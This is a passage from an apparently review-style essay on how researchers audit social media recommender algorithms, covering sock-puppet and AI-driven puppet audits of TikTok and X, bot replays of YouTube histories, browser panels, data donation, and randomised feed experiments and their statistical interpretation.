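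This platform is much simpler than Twitter. It shows only tweets from followed accounts, counts only likes and retweets, and treats every session as new, so nothing a user does affects what comes next. That makes it a fair test of follow counts and session lengths, but it can't show what happens when a puppet reacts to its feed differently than a person would.

### Blind puppets and users with preferences

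The simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues includes that feedback. It has 600 users, arranged from the most left-wing to the most right-wing, and 600 items: 75 Far Left, 125 Left, 200 Centre, 125 Right and 75 Far Right. Each item has a fixed value to each user. Far Right items are worth a lot to a few users at the right-wing end and very little to everyone else.

The recommender knows nothing about politics. It records each user's history as a row of ones and zeros, finds the ten users with the most similar histories, and scores each item j that user i has not yet consumed:

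score(i, j) = Σ cos(sᵢ, sₖ) × sₖⱼ / Σ cos(sᵢ, sₖ)

Here sᵢ is the history of user i, and sₖⱼ is 1 if user k has consumed item j and 0 otherwise. The cosine measures how much two histories overlap, and both sums run over the ten neighbours. An item scores highly for user i if the users most similar to user i have consumed it.

To fill these histories, every user first makes about 60 choices, each from 20 recommendations, and prefers items of higher value. The researchers then replace one user's history with a single item and let that user start again. They do this in two ways.

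In one simulation, the user picks at random from the recommendations, like a sock puppet that follows them blindly. The share of Far Left and Far Right recommendations grows whatever the starting item. For a user who starts with a Far Right item, the Far Right share rises from about 13% to about 17% in 20 steps. A likely reason is that fans of a small topic have nearly all consumed the same items. A single Far Right item in the user's history therefore makes the user closely resemble Far Right fans, and the recommender starts to suggest other items those fans consumed. Fans of the Centre spread their choices over 200 items, so a user with one Centre item resembles them less.

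In the other simulation, the user starts with an item from their favourite topic and chooses by value. Users who start in the Centre now rarely receive or pick extreme items. Users who start on the Far Right do not receive substantially more Far Right items than the blind users did. The recommender is the same in both simulations, so the difference comes from how users choose items and where they start.

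Horta Ribeiro and colleagues go further and conclude that the recommender "deamplifies" extreme content. For this they compare what users consume with what they would consume if they chose freely from the whole catalogue, in proportion to value:

benchmark(i, q) = total value to user i of the items in topic q / total value to user i of all items

This is a demanding benchmark for finding amplification. Suppose a user would choose Far Right items for half of their viewing if they could search the whole catalogue, but the recommender leads them to watch only a fifth. Under the model, this is deamplification, even though Far Right items make up only an eighth of the catalogue. Compared with a newest-first feed, the same recommender might well count as amplifying them.

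The researchers tried only one set of parameters and compared their result to an "existence proof", so the simulation does not establish that YouTube works this way. The model also does not test persuasion, because the users' tastes never change. If watching a Far Right item made the next one more appealing, users who choose by preference could drift too.

### Repeating TikTok audits after three years

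Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to reproduce two earlier audits, including the one by Boeker and Urman. The work took about nine person-months over five months. One earlier team had published incomplete code, and the other team's code was no longer accessible. TikTok had changed the structure of its web pages and changed it again several times during the project. Boeker and Urman had also given some of their accounts an interest in a sports event held in the year of their audit, which by 2025 was unlikely to appear in anyone's feed.

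The new audit ran in January and February 2025, more than three years after the original. As before, the researchers ran accounts in pairs, in which one account only watched videos and the other also liked some, followed creators or watched certain videos for longer. Boeker and Urman had found that following a creator changed the feed most, but in the new audit watching for longer had the strongest effect. The earlier studies had also found little extra effect from watching more than 75% of a video, whereas the new one found a strong effect when an account played videos four times. The new audit reproduced one earlier result, as about 36% of the videos matched an account's interests, within the 30% to 50% range that the other original audit had reported.

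The researchers then checked what TikTok had recorded by requesting the puppets' data under European data-protection law, which lets people obtain the data a company holds on them. The watch histories matched almost exactly, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. Likes and follows were also missing for non-automated accounts used only through the website, while actions taken in the mobile app appeared as expected.

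This undermines the main comparison. If TikTok ignored likes and follows from its website, the audit could not show how much they affect recommendations in the app. But their absence from the exported records does not prove that TikTok ignored them. In the accounts that liked videos on chosen topics, the share of videos on those topics fell for about 1,000 videos, then rose above the share in the accounts that watched such videos for longer. Mosnar and colleagues suggest that TikTok first tests a wide range of topics and then settles on those the user likes, but this would not explain the rise if the likes never registered.

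Some of the other changes may come from how similarity was measured. The researchers report that identical accounts' feeds had become less alike, with 10% similarity compared with 35% in the original study. But they compared hashtags, while Boeker and Urman had counted shared posts. The choice of measure also affected the location tests. On a strict hashtag measure, accounts in different countries were about a tenth as similar as American accounts were to each other. On a looser measure of the same feeds, similarity was about 65% between countries and 80% to 90% between American accounts.

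When the team ran some of its tests twice within the two months, the results did not differ significantly, so the audit was repeatable with the same method at about the same time. Because the comparison across three years involved new code, new interests and different measures, it cannot show how much of the difference came from TikTok itself.

### What AI-driven puppets can fix

An audit can mislead if its puppets behave unlike real users, if something fails technically, or if the system has changed since the audit. AI models help most with the first problem, but only with part of it.

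Scripted puppets are bad at identifying the content of videos. Those in the 2025 reproduction relied on hashtags such as "food" and "cats". Several of the same researchers later replaced the hashtags with an AI model, GPT-4.1, in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026). The model used each video's description and audio transcript. In tests, it identified the topic correctly in at least 95% of cases and the stance in at least 90%.

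This let them give a puppet two interests at once. They trained 32 accounts only on a polarising topic, but also had them watch any cooking videos TikTok offered. Over 15 days, cooking gradually took over the feeds of accounts trained on vaccines, climate change or the flat Earth. TikTok showed the eight climate accounts only six climate videos in total. It showed the eight accounts trained on US politics 5,117 political videos, and cooking never overtook politics in their feeds. Puppets with a single interest could not have shown this difference between topics.

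A puppet can recognise a video without reacting to it as a person would. These puppets watched every matching video to the end, liked it and bookmarked it, and skipped everything else after a second or two. On X, Morosini and colleagues let the model choose how to react, but told it to do something active at least once every five posts so that X would have enough to learn from.

To do better, auditors need data on how people behave, and platforms rarely share it. KInIT, the Slovak institute behind both of these TikTok audits, applied for TikTok's research data. According to its report *D2.1 Social media model and user interaction prediction methods* (2026), TikTok rejected it twice, accepted after two appeals that it was eligible, and then offered only a restricted service that did not meet its needs. The institute took many of its figures on typical users from marketing blogs instead. Auditors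 can use such figures to set a puppet's average viewing time, but not to determine what a worried parent does when a vaccine video comes up. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) argues more generally that a simulation is only as valid as its resemblance to reality, and calls for researchers to measure that resemblance.

A more sophisticated sock puppet cannot fix a platform's failure to record likes. Pecher and colleagues also used TikTok's website, where likes had gone missing in the earlier audit, although the site probably still recorded their puppets' watch times. Auditors can request the account records afterwards, as Mosnar and colleagues did, or use the mobile app, for which *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) develops a sock-puppet method. AI could help with smaller failures. For example, a program that reads the screen as an image might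 keep working when a site changes its code.

AI also cannot stop a finding from going out of date, but it can make the audit less work to repeat. Srba, Pecher and colleagues (2025), in *Model-based Algorithmic Auditing of Social Media AI Algorithms*, propose automating much of the process so that auditors can cover more platforms over longer periods. However, if the company behind the AI model updates or withdraws it between two rounds of the audit, the puppets' behaviour changes along with the platform. Auditors can avoid this by using a model whose weights they hold themselves.

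### The case for repeating the same audit

A puppet does not have to resemble a person to show that a platform has changed, as long as it behaves the same way each time. This is a good reply to the criticism that auditors' puppets are unrealistic. Morosini and colleagues say that their method requires only a fixed behaviour policy that is realistic enough to trigger personalisation, and suggest that regulators could run standard groups of accounts to check compliance. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter, even describes it as an advantage of automated audits that users' own activity does not obscure the algorithm's baseline.

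In symbols, let Yₜ(π) be the average share of some content that a platform serves at time t to accounts with behaviour policy π. Two rounds of the same audit estimate

Y₂(π) − Y₁(π)

An error that adds the same amount to the earlier and later measurements cancels out, as it does in a comparison between groups of puppets, so the change over time is still correct for these puppets.

A change measured with puppets that follow one policy may not match what real users experience, because real users behave differently. If a platform starts to give likes more weight, puppets that never like anything may detect no change, while the feeds of people who like many posts shift. Puppets' feeds can also change when those of app users do not, for example if the puppets use the website and it stops passing likes on to the recommender. Auditors can guard against both errors by running several different policies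 in every round and checking each time which actions the platform recorded.

Audits have no standard method, which makes it hard to explain why two audits of TikTok got opposite results. Ibrahim and colleagues found that its feed leaned Republican in 2024. In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues trained four accounts equally on left-wing and right-wing videos, and TikTok showed them mostly left-leaning ones. On a scale from −1 (all left) to +1 (all right), their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 over nine days. TikTok's recommender or the videos people posted may have changed, but the difference may also come from the method, since none of the 2024 accounts was trained on videos from both sides. Repeating the 2024 procedure would test whether the method is responsible.

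## Bots and panels built on real users' behaviour

A sock puppet needs a rule for what to watch next, and auditors usually have to invent one. Researchers with records of real people's viewing can instead replay someone's history on another account or study the records directly. The records also show how common each viewing pattern is.

### Four copies of one viewer

An outsider who wants to know how a recommender affected someone would ideally rerun that person's account with one thing changed. Morosini and colleagues point out that black-box access makes this impossible, because auditors can only observe accounts that actually run. Hosseinmardi and colleagues came close by running several bot copies of the same viewer at once.

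Their viewing histories came from a panel run by the research company Nielsen, which recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. Of these, 4,583 had watched at least 140 YouTube videos. The researchers cut these viewers' histories into 24,871 sequences of 120 videos and grouped the sequences by political content. About 66% were almost entirely centrist and only 1.12% were heavily far-right, so a random sample would have contained very few heavily far-right sequences. The researchers therefore chose 32 centrist sequences and 93 far-right ones. They call these 125 "focal users", but the far-right sequences came from a pool of 90 people, so some people appear more than once. The group with the most far-right viewing had 17 sequences.

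For each focal user, four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos at the same time. They played each video for half as long as the person had, up to a limit of ten minutes. One bot, the control, then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three were counterfactual bots, which stopped copying the person and chose their next 60 videos by a fixed rule:

- the top suggestion in the sidebar next to the video
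- a random choice from the top 30 sidebar suggestions
- a random choice from the top 15 videos on the home page

The researchers ran this 2.61 times per focal user on average, which produced 1,304 trajectories of 120 videos.

They gave each video the left–right score of its channel. The average score was zero and the standard deviation was 0.08, and anything more than two standard deviations to the right counted as far-right. They then defined

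preference = average score of the control bot's videos − average score of the counterfactual bot's videos

For centrist users the difference was small. For far-right users, all three rules led to less partisan viewing than the person's own choices, and the gap was wider for people who had watched more far-right videos. Under the top-suggestion rule, the gap was 0.003 wider for each additional far-right video among the first 60, so twenty more would correspond to an increase of 0.06, or three quarters of a standard deviation. The gap did not change over the 60 steps, so there was no sign that recommendations gradually led to more partisan viewing. Results were similar for far-left viewers, and again when the bots for the 17 heaviest far-right sequences also subscribed to the person's three most-visited channels.

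The paper also gives a "preference" figure for each rule: 0.029 for the top suggestion, 0.016 for random sidebar choices and 0.047 for the home page. These are the constants in a regression that also includes the numbers of centrist, right and far-right videos in the history. Unless the researchers centred those numbers, the constants are estimates for someone who had watched none of these videos. The direct comparison of the bots' paths is therefore a better guide to the size of the effect.

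The same design helped explain an earlier finding that people who watch several far-right videos in quick succession tend to watch more of them later. Their interests may have changed, or YouTube may respond to the burst by recommending too many similar videos. When bots copied such a burst and then followed recommendations, their partisan viewing generally fell further below the real person's than it did for bots without a burst. This suggests that the later increase came from the viewers' choices.

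### How quickly YouTube forgets

In another experiment, each bot watched 30 videos from one of 44 far-right sequences and then switched to a centrist viewer's history. Within about 30 centrist videos, the sidebar suggestions looked like those a centrist would get. The home page changed more slowly, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90 centrist ones. When the bots watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the sidebar adapted just as fast but the home page took longer.

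This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube's sidebar traps people who have lost interest. However, the bots switched completely, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the suggestions would fade for someone who is trying to give up a channel but still watches it now and then.

### Are these preferences the viewer's own?

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommender has, if anything, a moderating effect, and that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences. Whether this follows depends on what the control bot represents. Let

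- U be what a person watches on YouTube as it is
- F be what an identical account watches if it blindly follows recommendations
- N be what the person would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything

The study estimates U − F, but the recommender's effect on what the person watches is U − N, and no bot in the study measures N. The control bot copies choices that a real person made while YouTube was recommending videos, so it does not represent someone without a recommender. YouTube has said that recommendations account for 70% of watch time.

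Suppose a man would have watched 5 far-right videos out of 60 without a recommender (the numbers here are invented). Over two years YouTube suggested several far-right channels to him, he came to like them, and he now watches 20 out of 60. A bot that copies his history and then follows the top suggestions watches 12. By the study's measure his preference is positive (20 − 12 = 8 videos), and the recommender appears to moderate his viewing, even though it has quadrupled the number of far-right videos he watches. Another man, who found the same channels through a friend and would have watched 20 anyway, would leave the same record.

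The measured preference may therefore be partly a product of earlier recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues describe viewing as the result of a feedback loop between preferences and platform design, but they also call the preferences "exogenous", meaning that they come from outside that loop. Their design cannot establish this. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, whose simulated users had fixed tastes, suggested that later models include the influence of recommendations on tastes. A randomised experiment on X provides evidence of such influence, since it found effects of the algorithmic feed that persisted after people had switched it off.

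The bots' result is still informative despite this objection. If YouTube in early 2023 had been steering far-right viewers towards channels more extreme than those they already chose, the counterfactual bots should have ended up further right than the control, but on average they ended up closer to the centre. The way the researchers selected sequences can't easily explain this. They classified viewers by their first 60 videos, so some had probably just had an unusually partisan spell and would drift back towards their normal viewing in the next 60. That would pull the control bot towards the centre and narrow the gap between it and the counterfactual bots.

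The result is much weaker evidence about how these people became far-right viewers, and it doesn't show whether the videos changed their beliefs. In Annenberg School for Communication's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*, Hosseinmardi calls the gap an "intrinsic preference". A comparison of viewing paths is not enough to support either that phrase or the headline.

### Where a copied history differs from the original

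A replayed history is more realistic than an invented one, but YouTube may not treat the copy as it treated the original. The panel recorded only desktop viewing, so a person who mostly watched on a phone contributed a partial history. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. They had seen only 60 videos when they began to follow recommendations, while the original accounts could have been years old. The forgetting experiment suggests that the length of the history matters for the home page, where a longer far-right history had more lasting effects. The home-page bots might have received more partisan suggestions if they had copied more of each person's past.

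*Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) points out that Google can collect data when people visit news sites that include its services, and that this data may influence their YouTube recommendations. A bot that copies only someone's watch history lacks this data.

The control bot cannot react to anything new, because its next video is already fixed. In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained AI models on the recorded behaviour of short-video users, so that the simulated users could respond to whatever a platform offered. The range of content they received narrowed significantly as they kept watching. Simulated users trained this way behave more realistically, but the models still learn from choices that people made while a recommender was selecting what they saw.

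### A browser panel on YouTube

A browser panel records real users directly, so researchers don't need bots to copy them. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) analysed data from 1,181 Americans who had installed a browser extension. For a median of 133 days between July and December 2020, the extension saved both the videos people watched and the suggestions beside them, whereas the Nielsen panel had recorded only what people watched.

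The researchers looked at extremist channels and at "alternative" ones, a milder group that includes anti-woke commentators. Over the whole period, 15.4% of participants watched at least one alternative video and 6.1% watched at least one extremist video. Only 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist videos, which is about seven people in a sample of this size. (The 6.3% that Budak and colleagues report for the same months is less concentrated.)

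To count "rabbit holes", Chen and colleagues applied four conditions, each one narrowing the cases that had met the previous ones.

| Condition | Share of all video views | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It led to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
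| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Puppets cannot provide this information about prevalence. In the audit by Haroon and colleagues, 36.1% of puppets encountered a problematic channel. That figure is not directly comparable, because the studies used different lists of channels and one counted suggestions while the other counted clicks. Even so, it would be badly misleading as an estimate of how many people fall down rabbit holes. But 3.0% of YouTube's roughly 250 million American users would be 7.5 million people, although most of them might have had only a few such views.

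The panel also shows how people choose among suggestions. While participants were watching extremist videos, 54.3% of the suggestions shown beside those videos led to alternative or extremist videos, but 73.8% of the suggestions they followed did. Random clicking would have produced the lower figure. The counterfactual bot study also found that people already watching such material chose more of it than they would have by clicking at random. Auditors therefore cannot assume that people watch content in the proportions served.

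However, subscriptions are a weak way to separate preference from influence. Someone who discovered an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2018 and then subscribed would count in this study as a willing viewer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people who were likely to follow such recommendations may have subscribed before YouTube changed its recommender in 2019, which would leave fewer new cases to find in 2020. They treat their figures as lower bounds.

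About half of all views of alternative and extremist videos came from links outside YouTube, compared with 41.7% for mainstream news channels. Arriving from outside was only somewhat more common for the alternative and extremist videos, so these figures don't establish whether people were seeking them out.

Chen and colleagues also had 2018 survey answers for 851 of the participants. Hostile sexism, measured on a scale from 1 to 5, was the attitude most strongly linked to later viewing. Their model predicted 0.4 minutes of alternative videos a week for someone with the lowest score and 383 minutes for someone with the highest, though the interval for the second figure ran from 76 to 1,933. Because the survey came first, the later viewing cannot have caused these attitudes, but earlier viewing could have. The study did not test whether attitudes changed afterwards.

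### Volunteers on Twitter

Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, analysed the desktop feeds of 463 volunteers, most of whom probably heard about the project through French newspapers, radio or adverts on Twitter. To measure amplification, the researchers compared the tweets on each person's screen with everything the accounts they followed had posted, not with a newest-first feed.

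Toxic tweets made up about 2.2% of what followed accounts posted, and the feed amplified them by 48.7%, adding roughly one toxic tweet per 100. In an earlier month, with 101 participants, the amplification was 32.0%.

The political effects varied with the user. The feed showed far-left participants 21.8% more from the far-left accounts they followed. It showed the 33 centre-right participants 23.8% less from accounts that shared their views and 88.0% more from accounts further to the right, though the interval for that last estimate runs from 31% to 168%. There were too few far-right participants to analyse. Volunteers bring real follow lists, but the auditor cannot control how many people of each political leaning take part.

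These percentages leave out the roughly 37% of tweets that came from accounts the participants did not follow, which had no natural baseline. The baseline also depends on the assumption that users freely chose which accounts to follow. If someone followed an account because Twitter had suggested it, the recommender has already influenced the baseline.

Another way to use real accounts is to collect two feeds for the same person at the same moment. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) did this with a browser extension, and *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* later reanalysed its data from 806 Americans, collected in February 2023. Among 376 participants matched to balance left and right, Elon Musk's account appeared in the newest-first feeds of 94 and the algorithmic feeds of 179. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility in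 the algorithmic feeds of Democrats, Republicans and independents. That advantage disappeared after the researchers accounted for verification, agitating posts and attention from Musk.

The original study also asked participants what they thought of the tweets. According to Bouchaud and colleagues, participants were less likely to prefer the political tweets chosen by the engagement algorithm than those in a newest-first feed. So what people click on may differ from what they say they want, and a counterfactual bot's "preference" measures only behaviour.

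### Donated histories from TikTok

Browser extensions miss most of what people do on phones. Data donation can include it, because users export their own records from the platform and give them to researchers. In *Political content and news exposure of German TikTok users*, Wedel, Pfiffner and colleagues analysed 624 donated watch histories from the 2025 German federal election campaign. Political videos made up 5% of viewing on average in the two months before the vote. Most of these videos matched the person's stated political preferences, and they found no clear evidence that TikTok favoured extreme political content.

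*Filtered for You*, an audit of the same campaign by Weinmann, Denkovski and Giannaccini, gives a very different impression. Researchers ran five invented profiles by hand for five days just before the election, and 50.7% of the videos TikTok recommended were political. The audit used a broader definition of political content, which included subjects such as immigration and the economic crisis. The mix of profiles also matters. Four of the five were interested in politics, and between 56% and 79% of their TikTok videos were political. The fifth was not interested in politics and was recommended no political videos. If nine in ten users behaved like the fifth profile and the rest like the average of the other four, the overall share based on these measurements would be about 7%.

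Even in real users' feeds, the measured share of political content can depend on how "political" is defined. In *What's Political on TikTok?*, Greenfield, Wang and colleagues had 366 Americans label videos in their own feeds in 2023. On average, participants considered 16.85% of the videos political. Of all the labels, 5.8% were "explicitly political", close to the German figure, and another 9.9% were "implicitly political". When several people saw the same video, they agreed on whether it was political in 78% of cases.

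Donors are not typical users. According to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Politics on TikTok*, an earlier report on the German project, around 80% of the project's 681 donors voted for the Greens or the Left Party. Their histories are useful for checking whether TikTok pushed right-wing videos at left-wing users, and these donors rarely saw videos from channels affiliated with the far-right party AfD. The histories provide little evidence about what AfD voters saw.

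Donated files are often incomplete. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), 466 participants donated TikTok data, but only 119 files contained a watch history. Some projects also let donors delete entries before handing over their data. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* (Wedel and Ohme, 2026) examined this practice. Deleting entries protects privacy, but the entries people most want to hide may be the ones a study of harmful content needs. Some donations don't show what people saw. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) collected the pages and groups that 1,115 users followed, which shows what could have reached them but not what Facebook put in their feeds.

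Sample size limits what any of these methods can show about the heaviest users. Hosseinmardi and colleagues needed a panel of almost 88,000 people to find 90 with heavy far-right viewing. A study of 600 volunteers might include one or none, unless researchers recruit the group they are worried about. *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a review, describes a project that did this for eating disorders. The project analysed more than a million videos from donated data and found that TikTok disproportionately served dieting, exercise and pro-eating-disorder videos to users with eating disorders, regardless of what they had liked. An average over all users could easily have hidden this. But likes are only one signal. People who are already ill may watch such videos for longer, and TikTok may respond to that. The videos may also make the illness worse, and a record of what people watched cannot show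 how much each effect contributes.

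## Randomised experiments on people who use feeds

For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election campaign. They randomly assigned consenting users of each platform to either their usual ranked feed or one that showed the newest posts first. They then measured users' attitudes, so the difference between the groups directly estimates T, the effect on belief.

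The newest-first feed showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, it also showed them less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. People spent much less time on the platforms, but over three months the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* describes a companion experiment in which removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds also had no detectable effect on opinions.

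The chronological feed changed several things at once, and some of their effects may have cancelled out. For example, more untrustworthy content could have made people angrier while less incivility calmed them down. The result is therefore good evidence about the effect of switching to a chronological feed, but weaker evidence about the effect of any one kind of content.

### Five videos in one sitting

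Another possible reason for the null result is that Facebook's usual feed was not slanted enough to matter. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023) tested recommendations designed to be more slanted than YouTube's own.

The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, along with the recommendations YouTube had attached to them. Participants answered a survey and returned a week later. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a first video and one of two recommenders. After every video, the site offered four more. The slanted recommender mostly offered videos on the same side as the last one, while the balanced recommender offered an equal mix of both sides. People could watch or skip up to five videos before a final survey.

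Many older experiments on persuasion made everyone watch the same film, so their results included its effect on people who would never have chosen it. Here the researchers changed only the choices on offer, so any effect on attitudes had to come from what people chose, as it would on a real site.

The preprint reports three experiments with 7,851 people, and the version published in 2025 reports four with nearly 9,000. The slanted recommender changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their policy attitudes.

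Liu and colleagues say that their results do not rule out YouTube as a radicalising force, because they did not test long-term exposure or look for unusually susceptible groups. They also warn that some effects are too small for an academic experiment to detect. A single session is too short for a viewer's habits to change, whereas someone who discovers a channel on YouTube may subscribe and see its videos for years.

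### Seven weeks on X

If an algorithm changes people's views early on and the change lasts, switching it off years later may have no effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) therefore tested switching the algorithm on as well as off. They explained in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that earlier work had only switched the algorithm off for people who might have used it for years.

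The survey company YouGov recruited active X users in the United States in July 2023. At the time, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic "For You" feed, X's default, and 24% the chronological "Following" feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X was not involved. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the last.

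This amounts to two experiments, one for each starting feed. Of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, 580 were assigned to switch to the algorithmic feed and 626 to stay. Of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 were assigned to switch to the chronological feed and 1,918 to stay. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The main results are intention-to-treat effects, meaning average differences between the groups as assigned, whether or not people complied.

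Switching the algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of attitudes to policies and current news. In the group that switched, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The group that switched also had a larger share with negative views of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky (40.9% compared with 33.4%).

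Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed partisanship or affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other).

### Do the two effects differ?

A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the effects differ. The two estimates could be close together, with one just above the threshold for significance and the other just below it.

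If the choice of feed affected everyone equally, switching the algorithm on and switching it off would have equal and opposite effects, apart from chance. Gauthier and colleagues describe a formal test of this symmetry. Readers can also approximate the test from the published effects and P values, because the two groups contain different people.

For the policy and news index, the P values imply standard errors of about 0.043 for switching on and 0.023 for switching off. The sum of the effects is 0.124 + 0.017 = 0.141, with a standard error of √(0.043² + 0.023²) = 0.049, which puts it 2.9 standard errors from zero. The table gives the same calculation for other outcomes.

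| Outcome (effects in sd) | Switching on | Switching off | Sum | Approximate P for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and news index | 0.124 | 0.017 | 0.141 | 0.004 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 | 0.146 | 0.005 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 | 0.130 | 0.01 |
| Following conservative activists | 0.185 | −0.010 | 0.175 | 0.03 |
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | −0.055 | 0.085 | 0.19 |
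| Partisanship and affective polarisation | −0.004 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.93 |

The asymmetry in political attitudes is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. People also used X more when the algorithm was turned on and perhaps a little less when it was turned off, but these effects on engagement could be equal and opposite.

### Why the starting point might matter

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm introduces people to accounts that they then follow. They collected lists of the accounts 2,387 participants followed at the end of the experiment. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The increase in following political activists came entirely from conservative activists, and the following of liberal accounts did not change significantly.

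At the end, the researchers also checked these people's chronological feeds. Conservative accounts' share of posts was 9.0 percentage points higher (95% interval 2.6 to 15.5) in the group that had switched to the algorithm. Switching the algorithm off at that point would not have restored the old feed. Long-standing users of the algorithm may have gone through the same change years earlier.

A simple model shows how much of the effect would have to last. Let r be the algorithm's effect on attitudes while it is on, and f the lasting effect of having used it. For someone new to the algorithm, switching it on has an effect of r + f. For someone who has used it for a long time, switching it off has an effect of −r. The estimates for the index then give

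r + f = 0.124 and −r = 0.017, so r = −0.017 and f = 0.141

Since r is indistinguishable from zero, nearly all of the effect would be lasting. This would also fit the results of experiments in which people left Facebook altogether, losing both the ranking and the accounts they followed. According to Gauthier and colleagues, leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation in 2018. In 2020 it reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, though that effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

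The model assumes that people on the chronological feed were new to the algorithm, which is doubtful because the algorithm is the default and many of them had probably used it before choosing to leave it. It also assumes that both groups would react alike, but the chronological users were older, more often white and more often college-educated. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but it could not adjust for unmeasured traits. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who want more control over their feed, for example, might also react differently to what it contains.

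The link between following and attitudes is also uncertain, because the researchers randomised the feed but not the new follows. Someone whose opinions had already shifted might follow conservative activists as a result. To test whether the effect lasts, researchers could switch the algorithm on for randomly chosen people and later switch it off for a random half of them. People's starting feed would then no longer depend on their own choice.

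### One difference in exposure, two effects on belief

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* compared the chronological and algorithmic feeds of real users. Comparing one account's two feeds in this way gives a single difference in exposure. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one changes a user's exposure by that difference, and switching the other way changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction.

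If this difference determined the effect on beliefs, the two switches would also have equal and opposite effects, but on X they did not. Even with a perfect audit of real accounts, researchers could not have predicted these effects without knowing which feed people started on and how such people respond. This is true whether the asymmetry comes from people's past use of the algorithm or from differences between the people who choose each feed.

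Even if a comparison made at one moment is symmetrical, what people saw over the seven weeks may not have been. Among the 599 participants who recorded their feeds at the end, switching the algorithm on had raised the share of conservative posts by 0.35 standard deviations, while switching it off had made no significant difference. The sample is small, but beliefs may have followed the exposure people built up over time. To measure that exposure, an auditor would need accounts that acquire new follows as people do, and the AI-driven puppets on X almost never followed anyone.

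The size of the effect is also hard to explain as a proportional response to the change in exposure. Conservative posts were only 2.9 percentage points more common in the algorithmic feed. In the invented example of a slanted recommender, a complete change in exposure moved attitudes by 0.2 sd. At that rate, 2.9 points would move attitudes by about 0.006 sd, and the measured effect was about twenty times larger. To produce even the lower end of the measured effect's interval, 0.04 sd, a complete change in exposure would have to move attitudes by 1.4 sd.

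This may be partly because the share of conservative posts is a poor summary of what changed. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while political activists supplied 21.5% and 27.3%. An audit that scored only left–right slant would have missed the drop in posts from news organisations, the largest of these changes.

The response also seems to have differed between groups. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and Independents. Yet attitudes changed mainly among Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to test such differences reliably. If the pattern is real, the people whose feeds changed more responded less, so the covariance between exposure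 and response was negative.

### Changing one kind of post

Switching feeds changes thousands of posts in many ways at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested a narrower change by reranking posts that express partisan animosity. They recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed the study. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed, sent the posts to a language model for scoring, and reordered them within about three seconds.

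The model checked posts for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. A political post with at least four of them counted as hostile. Such posts made up 10.6% of what people saw before the intervention. After three days of normal use, the extension moved hostile posts down some participants' feeds for a week. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feed order was unchanged.

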